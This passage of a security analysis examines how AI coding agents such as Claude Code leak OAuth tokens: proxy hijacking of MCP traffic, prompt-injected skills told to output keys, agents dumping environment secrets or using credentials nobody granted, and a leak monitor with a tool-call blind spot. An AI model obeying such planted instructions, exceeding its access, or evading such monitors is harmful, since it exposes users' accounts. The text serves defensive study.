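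Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) considers a worse case, in which malicious code has already run as the user. In Mitiga's demonstration, code in a software package changed Claude Code's settings to send requests for an MCP server through the attacker's proxy. Claude Code then sent its token through the proxy, and the connection kept working normally for the user.

The malicious code also put the attacker's server address back each time Claude Code started, even if the user had corrected it. Any replacement token therefore went through the proxy too. A defender has to remove the malicious code and restore the settings before signing in again, or the attacker will get the new token as well.

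Mitiga says the MCP tokens are stored in plaintext in the settings file, whereas Silverfort found them in the keychain item on a Mac. Mitiga doesn't say which operating system it tested. VPNCentral's *Claude Code MCP Traffic Can Be Hijacked to Steal OAuth Tokens* cites Anthropic's documentation that the settings file can contain OAuth session data, but this may refer to the account details that Silverfort also found in that file. The attack works with either storage location because it captures the token in transit.

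Anthropic ruled Mitiga's report out of scope two days after receiving it, saying that the user had to consent earlier in the chain. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* notes that Anthropic had responded similarly to a similar report from the security company Adversa. Mitiga accepts that the decision is defensible, since an attacker who can run code on a machine can do many other things. But it objects that most such code steals what it can once and exits, while this theft continues.

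Anthropic's three decisions are consistent. It fixed the flaw Check Point reported, where the attacker controlled only a repository, and declined to treat the other two issues as vulnerabilities because they require an attacker to already be running code in the user's account. That is a reasonable way to decide what counts as a vulnerability, but it is less useful for deciding what to harden, because developers install packages from strangers every day.

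Some measures that other tools already use would help here. Grafana's gcx ties each stored credential to its server's address, so the credential becomes unusable if the address changes. This would stop a client from sending a saved token to the proxy, but it wouldn't stop a user from signing in again through the proxy. DPoP would also help, because Claude Code would sign each proof for the proxy's address and the real server would reject that proof.

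### What detection adds

Until Anthropic tightens the rule, Silverfort recommends an alert whenever Apple's command-line tool reads Claude Code's keychain item for another program. The monitoring software has to trace which program started the tool, because Claude Code also uses it to read the item. Companies with endpoint monitoring can do this, but a developer working alone usually can't. On Windows and Linux, the equivalent is an alert when any other program opens Claude Code's credentials file. Users can move that file, so an alert that covers only the default location will miss some installations.

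Detecting Mitiga's attack requires different monitoring, because no unusual program reads a token. Mitiga advises companies to keep a list of approved MCP servers and to watch for changed addresses and new proxies on developers' machines. The connected service's logs are less helpful. When Mitiga used a captured token through Claude, the audit log at Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software, showed the real user and an Anthropic network address, leaving only the pattern of work as a possible sign of the attack.

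An alert on the laptop comes after malware has read the token, so it helps only if somebody revokes the token quickly. A keychain prompt can prevent the theft if the malware can't get the prompt approved. Detection and a tighter access rule therefore complement each other, and companies have no reason to wait for one before adopting the other.

The service can also look for signs of theft. A token used on one machine and then on another is a strong sign, and Silverfort and Okta both sell products that look for this. Okta describes browsers built for loading stolen sessions. Many of these browsers can also send traffic through a proxy so that the login doesn't appear to jump between distant places, which Okta says makes the misuse harder, but not impossible, to detect.

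Anthropic used this kind of detection in August 2026, when it began locking users out of accounts whose login sessions infostealers had stolen (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). The lockouts limited the damage but came after the theft, and some users first learned of the infection when they lost access.

Short sessions don't remove the need for detection. Anthropic offers companies a gateway through which developers sign in with their work accounts, for sessions of about an hour. Silverfort set one up and repeated its test. The refresh credential was still in the same keychain item, and a thief with a copy could keep obtaining new sessions until the company disabled the user's account. The thief needs access to the company's private network, which rules out some attackers but not malware on the laptop.

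Sources disagree on what to do after a theft. Silverfort tells users to log out of Claude Code, log in again and replace any API keys. MacSouverain warns that logging out on the laptop only deletes the local copy, and that Anthropic's servers keep accepting the stolen token for several days. It recommends ending all sessions from the account's online settings. Ending all sessions is safer because it doesn't depend on which source is right. The user should do this from a clean machine and treat every other credential on the infected one as stolen.

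### A test that would settle more of the dispute

A laboratory could measure how much a tighter rule helps by running recent Mac infostealers and malicious packages on test machines that store the same dummy token in three ways: in an item that trusts Apple's general tool, in an item bound to one signed program, and in an item in the newer data protection keychain, which has no dialog for the user to approve. Some runs would simulate a user who types the password when asked, and others a user who refuses. The laboratory would record how often a token leaves the machine in usable form. If the bound item does much better only when the user refuses, Anthropic is right about infostealers and Silverfort is right about install scripts.

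When Anthropic locks an account after a theft, it may be able to tell from its records whether the stolen credential came from a browser or from Claude Code, and whether the victim used a Mac. If it tightens the keychain rule, it could compare thefts of Claude Code tokens from Macs before and after the update. Windows and Linux could serve as a control, since token storage there wouldn't have changed. If thefts fell clearly on Macs alone, that would be the first direct evidence that an access rule stops real thieves.

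## How tokens reach the model, and whether leaks can be caught

A token can leave a laptop without any malware, in the text that the harness sends to the model. Some defenders would filter that text and monitor what the model writes, which works with existing tools. Others would keep the token out of the text, as Kenney and colleagues propose in the title of their paper on vaults. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* also argues for this, though Docker sells a sandbox built on the idea.

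### Five routes into the context

Suppose Gmail starts rejecting the developer's mail searches, and she asks the agent to find out why. Many of the sensible steps they would take next can bring the token into the context.

A user asking for help with a failing request may paste it into the chat with the token included. Rules about which files the agent may open don't apply to what the user types.

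The agent may open the mail tool's configuration file. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 worked. It partly blames quick-start guides that tell developers to paste credentials into these files. The count covers only published files, so private laptops presumably hold many more. GitGuardian also analysed 6,943 machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack through software packages. Most were build servers, and together the machines held 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine.

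The agent may print the environment to check whether the token's variable is set. Udinmwen (2026) reports such a case in the TechRadar article *'I leaked secrets'*. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file, so it collected all of the PC's environment variables and exposed working passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and leaked production passwords and HR tokens. A warning given in one session has no effect on the next unless somebody saves it. TechRadar tags the story with NordLayer AI Scout, a commercial product, so the case may come from a vendor. The case shows that the failure can recur, but not how often agents do this.

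The environment may also contain values the developer didn't put there. Knostic, a security company, reported that Claude Code silently loaded the contents of `.env` files into memory, probably through a common software library. A harmless-looking command that displays a variable could then reveal a key, even if the agent had never opened the file.

If none of this explains the failure, the agent may turn on debug logging, which often shows the whole request, including its authorization header. Or it may retry the search and get an error message that repeats the header. On a developer's screen, that output would disappear when she closed the window, but an agent's harness adds it to the model's context.

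### Agent add-ons that print credentials

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this happens with skills like those OpenClaw uses. They searched the text and code of 17,022 skills, a random tenth of the SkillsMP marketplace, for signs of careless credential handling and found 3,156 candidates.

They ran each candidate with Claude Code in its own container. The container held fake credentials, each with a unique marker that would identify the skill if the credential leaked. Every skill did its normal job three times, then three more times with content containing a hidden instruction, such as to output the key. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 suspicious cases by hand.

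They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. At that rate, the whole marketplace would have about 5,200 such skills. Of the 520, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials by mistake, 352 of them through console logs, debugging output or similar places. One skill for Google Workspace printed the access token and the refresh token. A developer who used it to search her mail would get her results and have no reason to suspect that her refresh token was now in the model's context.

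The paper attributes 73.5% of vulnerabilities to debug logging, but that is its share of the 1,371 issues caused by mistakes. Its share of all 1,708 issues is 59%. The paper also describes 466 skills as leaking during normal execution, although 237 of the 520 leaked at most once in their three ordinary runs and were classified by their behavior under attack. "Normal execution" presumably includes doing an ordinary job on a hostile page. A credential in the model's context is exposed, but someone still has to extract it or find a copy to steal it.

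### Copies on the laptop and in public code

A token that enters the context is also saved with the session, so a refresh token can end up in a user's chat history, as Polencic's did. When a long session fills the context, many harnesses have the model write a summary and continue from that. A summary of the mail problem could easily include the failing request. Some agents also keep memory files and load them into later sessions, so a token saved there can reappear in the context weeks after the debugging ends.

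The model may also write the token itself into code instead of the name of an environment variable. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets detected in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. According to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026), 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

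That comparison doesn't show that the model caused the extra leaks. People who let an agent co-author commits may be less experienced, or may work more often on new projects that connect to many services. A person could also have typed the secret before the agent committed the file. Separating these explanations would require tracing each secret to the session that produced the commit.

Approving a command can also save a copy of a token. Lakera, a security company, explains that choosing "allow always" for a command in Claude Code writes the exact command into `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. If the command contains a token, the file will too, and a developer who publishes the whole folder will expose it.

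TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 (about one in 13) contained live credentials.

The security firm Apiiro looked for the same problem on GitHub, but published counts of its results disagree. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in Git history, shared settings and chat transcripts. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) reports 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file.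 By any of these counts, the leak is common enough to justify a team searching its own repositories, including committed transcripts, which may contain anything from the context.

Tokens can also leak in images. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Markovic doesn't report tokens among them, but a screenshot of a terminal or settings page can easily show one, and a scanner that searches text won't find it.

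### Copies held by AI providers

The developer cannot control the copies sent with each request to the model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment that tracked such copies. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a decoy secret. The decoys included keys to empty Amazon accounts, passwords and unique web addresses (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Each decoy went to one provider in one prompt, so any later attempt to use it showed where the leak was.

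According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, companies that run models for others. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos contacted them. Resellers were also reading prompts and passing them to companies that should never have received them. They did this even with requests marked for zero data retention, which asks the provider not to keep the prompt.

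OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, removed three of them on 22 November. It also stopped treating 125 endpoints as suitable for zero-retention requests. OpenRouter said its own systems had not been breached.

The experiment shows that a retention setting can't protect a token from a provider that ignores the setting or has an intruder in its systems. It doesn't measure how likely any one prompt is to leak, and its results from inference providers and resellers may not apply to someone who buys access directly from a large AI company.

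### What revocation can still undo

The developer can delete her transcript, but she can't delete a provider's log or a stranger's copy of a repository. Chen and colleagues found more than 50 independent copies of skills that still contained credentials the original developers had removed. If she revokes the grant, copies of her tokens become useless once the last access token expires.

Revoking the leaked token can't recall mail that somebody has already read, and it doesn't close an account that a thief took over with a password-reset link from her inbox. If the token allowed writes to a repository, she has to check the repository for changes made with it.

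Many people never revoke leaked secrets. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested a set of leaked secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. These secrets had been in public code, where the owner had some chance of hearing about the leak, whereas a token in a session transcript usually triggers no alert.

### Ignore files and instructions to the model

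An ignore file lists paths that the agent's file tools should not open. It is easy to set up and prevents a common accident, in which an agent exploring a project opens `.env` because it looks relevant.

The rule covers only a path, but the token may also be elsewhere. If the harness has loaded the file into its environment, as Knostic described, the agent can get the token without opening the file. A shell command may also read the file unless the sandbox blocks the same path. The ignore file has no effect on debug logs, error messages or pasted text.

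Instructions to the model are even weaker, as Claude showed when it read a forbidden `.env` file. AI developers' safety reports (system cards) also describe models using credentials that nobody had given them for the task.

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions help prevent leaks when a model already holds secrets. They gave seven models invented passwords and personal details, then asked them to sign in at a given address or sort an inbox. Some web pages were genuine and others were phishing pages. They counted a leak only when the model submitted the details to an unauthorised address.

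When the user asked for a sign-in, the models leaked details in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) of phishing runs. Giving the model the official address and telling it to compare it with the page's address worked best. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and five of the seven models both leaked less and completed more genuine sign-ins.

A general policy of releasing details only to trusted destinations had mixed effects on the inbox task. GPT-5.6-luna's leak rate fell by 31.3 percentage points, and it completed more legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell by 10.5 points, but its completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 56.3 points. A model can also have a low leak rate because it does little. When sorting the inbox, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing runs but failed to submit the form in 88.3% of legitimate ones.

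The models also consistently failed to treat an unencrypted connection as a warning sign. Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of cases where the address was right but the connection was unencrypted, compared with 9.4% where the address was misspelled. A broker that sends a credential only to a fixed, encrypted address would block both kinds of leak without relying on the model to detect them.

The benchmark used passwords and phishing pages, so its rates don't carry over to OAuth tokens, and newer models may do better. But it does test a model's ability to decide who should receive a secret, and protecting tokens by instructing the model depends on that ability.

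### Redaction by pattern and by value

The harness receives every tool result before the model does, so it can remove tokens at that point. It can look for strings that resemble credentials, or for the exact values of credentials it already has.

Pattern matching works well for tokens that start with a distinctive prefix. It is much less reliable for tokens that are plain random strings, which may look just like file hashes or message IDs. A filter that removes every such string also removes information the agent needs.

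Chen and colleagues searched 17,022 skills for keywords and credential prefixes. The search flagged 8,679, but only 520 of those, or one in 17, turned out to leak credentials. A redaction filter would do better because it looks for actual credential values, while the keyword search also flagged instructions that merely mentioned an API key. But the researchers found most of the leaks only by considering a skill's written instructions together with its code, which pattern matching can't do.

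Exact matching should produce almost no false alarms. If the harness has the developer's Gmail token, it can replace that string in every log and error message, much as Docker's proxy does. But exact matching misses any token the harness doesn't already have, such as one the service has just issued or the key to another account that the developer pasted into the chat.

Tokens have to be redacted before the text enters the model's context. Filtering only the final answer leaves the token in the request to the provider, in the saved session and in any summary.

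### Decoy tokens

A decoy is a fake credential that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. Moore's experiment is good evidence that decoys can reveal unnoticed leaks, since three companies learned from it that they had intruders.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, shows how little time the alarm leaves. The writer helps run a set of decoy machines that served fake Amazon cloud keys. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. The operator's search list also included files that belong to Claude Code and the Cursor editor.

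If a real token had been next to one of those decoys, a person reading the alert would have been too late to stop its first use. An automatic system might revoke the real token quickly enough to limit the damage if someone had already linked the alert to the grant. Otherwise, the developer mainly learns from the decoy that a theft has occurred, which is still valuable because she can end it the same day instead of months later.

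Decoys could also catch an agent that takes credentials to finish a task. An agent that tries a decoy deploy key after its own key fails has shown that it will use access nobody gave it, and no real account is at risk. However, the alarm goes off only if the agent or thief tries the decoy, so a real token that leaks alone won't trigger it.

### Chauhan and Revankar's test of internal monitoring

A text filter can miss a token that the model has encoded or paraphrased. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (June 2026), Chauhan and Revankar tried to detect the leak from the model's internal activity, before it writes anything. They combined this with decoys and a running score for slow leaks. The tests that required internal access used four small open models: Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

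The internal monitor works as follows:

1. While the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each piece of text. The monitor reads the lists from the last quarter of the layers.
2. It reads them at the end of the prompt. These models process text in order, so the numbers at the position of a credential can't reflect an instruction that comes after it.
3. For each layer, it calculates how far the numbers are from their average over 500 harmless prompts, scaling each difference by how much that number normally varies.
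4. A small neural network turns these distances into a decision about whether the model is about to reveal a credential.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the internal monitor had an AUROC of 0.998, meaning a 99.8% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Searching the output for the credential had an AUROC of 0.73. The monitor also stayed accurate when the attack asked for an encoded credential, because it doesn't depend on what the output looks like.

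The decoys are fake credentials in the model's context that resemble real ones. If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β), where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With one real token, four decoys and a β of 1%, the chance is about 79%. But if the context shows which token the agent has just used successfully with Gmail, the attacker can take that one, and the decoys won't reveal the theft.

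The table gives the results for single attacks. The researchers measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Defence | Attacks detected | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Filter on the model's output | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Decoys alone | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Decoys and incoming-text filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Decoys and running score, without internal access | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
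| Internal monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The full system clearly outperforms the ordinary text filters in this test, but its error rates would still matter in daily use. An agent that makes 500 harmless requests a day would cause about nine false alarms. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of getting at least one past a detector that catches 94% of attempts, unless an earlier alarm ended the session.

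The running score is for attacks that extract a secret a little at a time. It estimates how much each reply reveals about the credentials, adds up the estimates, and blocks further replies when the total reaches a limit. The method can't assign more than log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, to one reply. It needs at least three replies to reach the 10-bit limit used in the test, so it can't stop a whole token from leaking in one reply.

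The running score detected 90% of the slow attacks in 50 invented 20-turn conversations, without blocking harmless ones. A standard safety filter that checked each reply separately detected 12%. The running score acted at turn nine on average, when part of the secret could already have leaked. It missed attacks that finished early, and an attacker could reset it by starting a new conversation.

Chauhan and Revankar describe their results as preliminary. The system doesn't examine credentials in tool-call arguments, which the paper calls a "severe structural blind spot", and this matters more for agents than the use of small models. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email would probably send a token out in a web request, a shell command or another email, all of which are tool calls. The 94% therefore covers only leaks in the model's written replies, not the route an attacker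 would most likely use against a coding agent. The paper recommends checking tool calls for decoys and cumulative leakage before the harness runs them.

The internal monitor also needs access to the model's activity, which providers of closed models don't give their customers. Anthropic or OpenAI could run a similar monitor on their own servers, but a developer using Claude Code or Codex can't add one.

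The prototype's tools get their real credentials from a separate store, much as they would from a broker. Where tools can do this, the model doesn't need to see a real credential, and the monitor becomes a second line of defence for tokens that enter the context by accident.

### A fair comparison of filtered and brokered agents

Filters are good at catching tokens carelessly exposed in plain text, but they often miss a token that has been transformed or appears in a form nobody anticipated. A broker has different gaps, which the table shows for a setup where the broker holds the only stored copy of the token and a sandbox keeps the agent away from it.

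| Event | Agent with filters | Agent with a broker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a listed configuration file | An ignore rule stops it, if the sandbox blocks the path too | The file contains no token |
| A command prints the environment or a request header | Redaction works if it knows the token's value or format | The output contains only a placeholder |
| The model encodes or splits a token before sending it | Text filters often miss it | The model has no token to encode |
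| A tool takes a screenshot that shows a token | Text filters miss it | The agent's own tools have no token to display |
| The user pastes a token into the chat | Redaction may recognise the format | The token enters the context |
| A service returns a new token | Redaction may miss it | The token enters the context unless the broker removes it |
| A hostile email gets the agent to delete mail | Token filters don't apply | The broker adds the token and the deletion succeeds |

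None of the studies tests both filters and a broker on the same tasks. A useful comparison would give one model the same tasks in four arrangements: no protection, filters only, a broker only, and both. Each run would have its own OAuth token for a test mail service, so the researchers could trace any copy of a token to the run that produced it.

The tasks should include ordinary debugging in which requests fail and tools print headers, since most accidental leaks seem to happen this way. Some runs should include hostile emails written by people who know which filter is in use. Others should give the agent too few permissions to finish the task and leave a token with broader permissions accessible.

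After each run, the researchers would search the context, saved session, summaries, memory files, code and outgoing tool calls for the token, including encoded and partial copies. They would also count completed tasks, false alarms, and harmful actions that didn't require a leak. Even 300 runs without a leak would be consistent with a true leak rate of about 1% per run, which is high for an agent that works all day.

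If the filtered agents leaked no more often than the brokered ones, even against attackers who knew the filter, most developers could do without a broker. If the filtered agents leaked mainly under attack, filters might be enough for an agent that reads only its owner's files, but not for one that reads mail from strangers. If they leaked during ordinary debugging, developers would have reason to keep tokens out of the context even when nobody is attacking.
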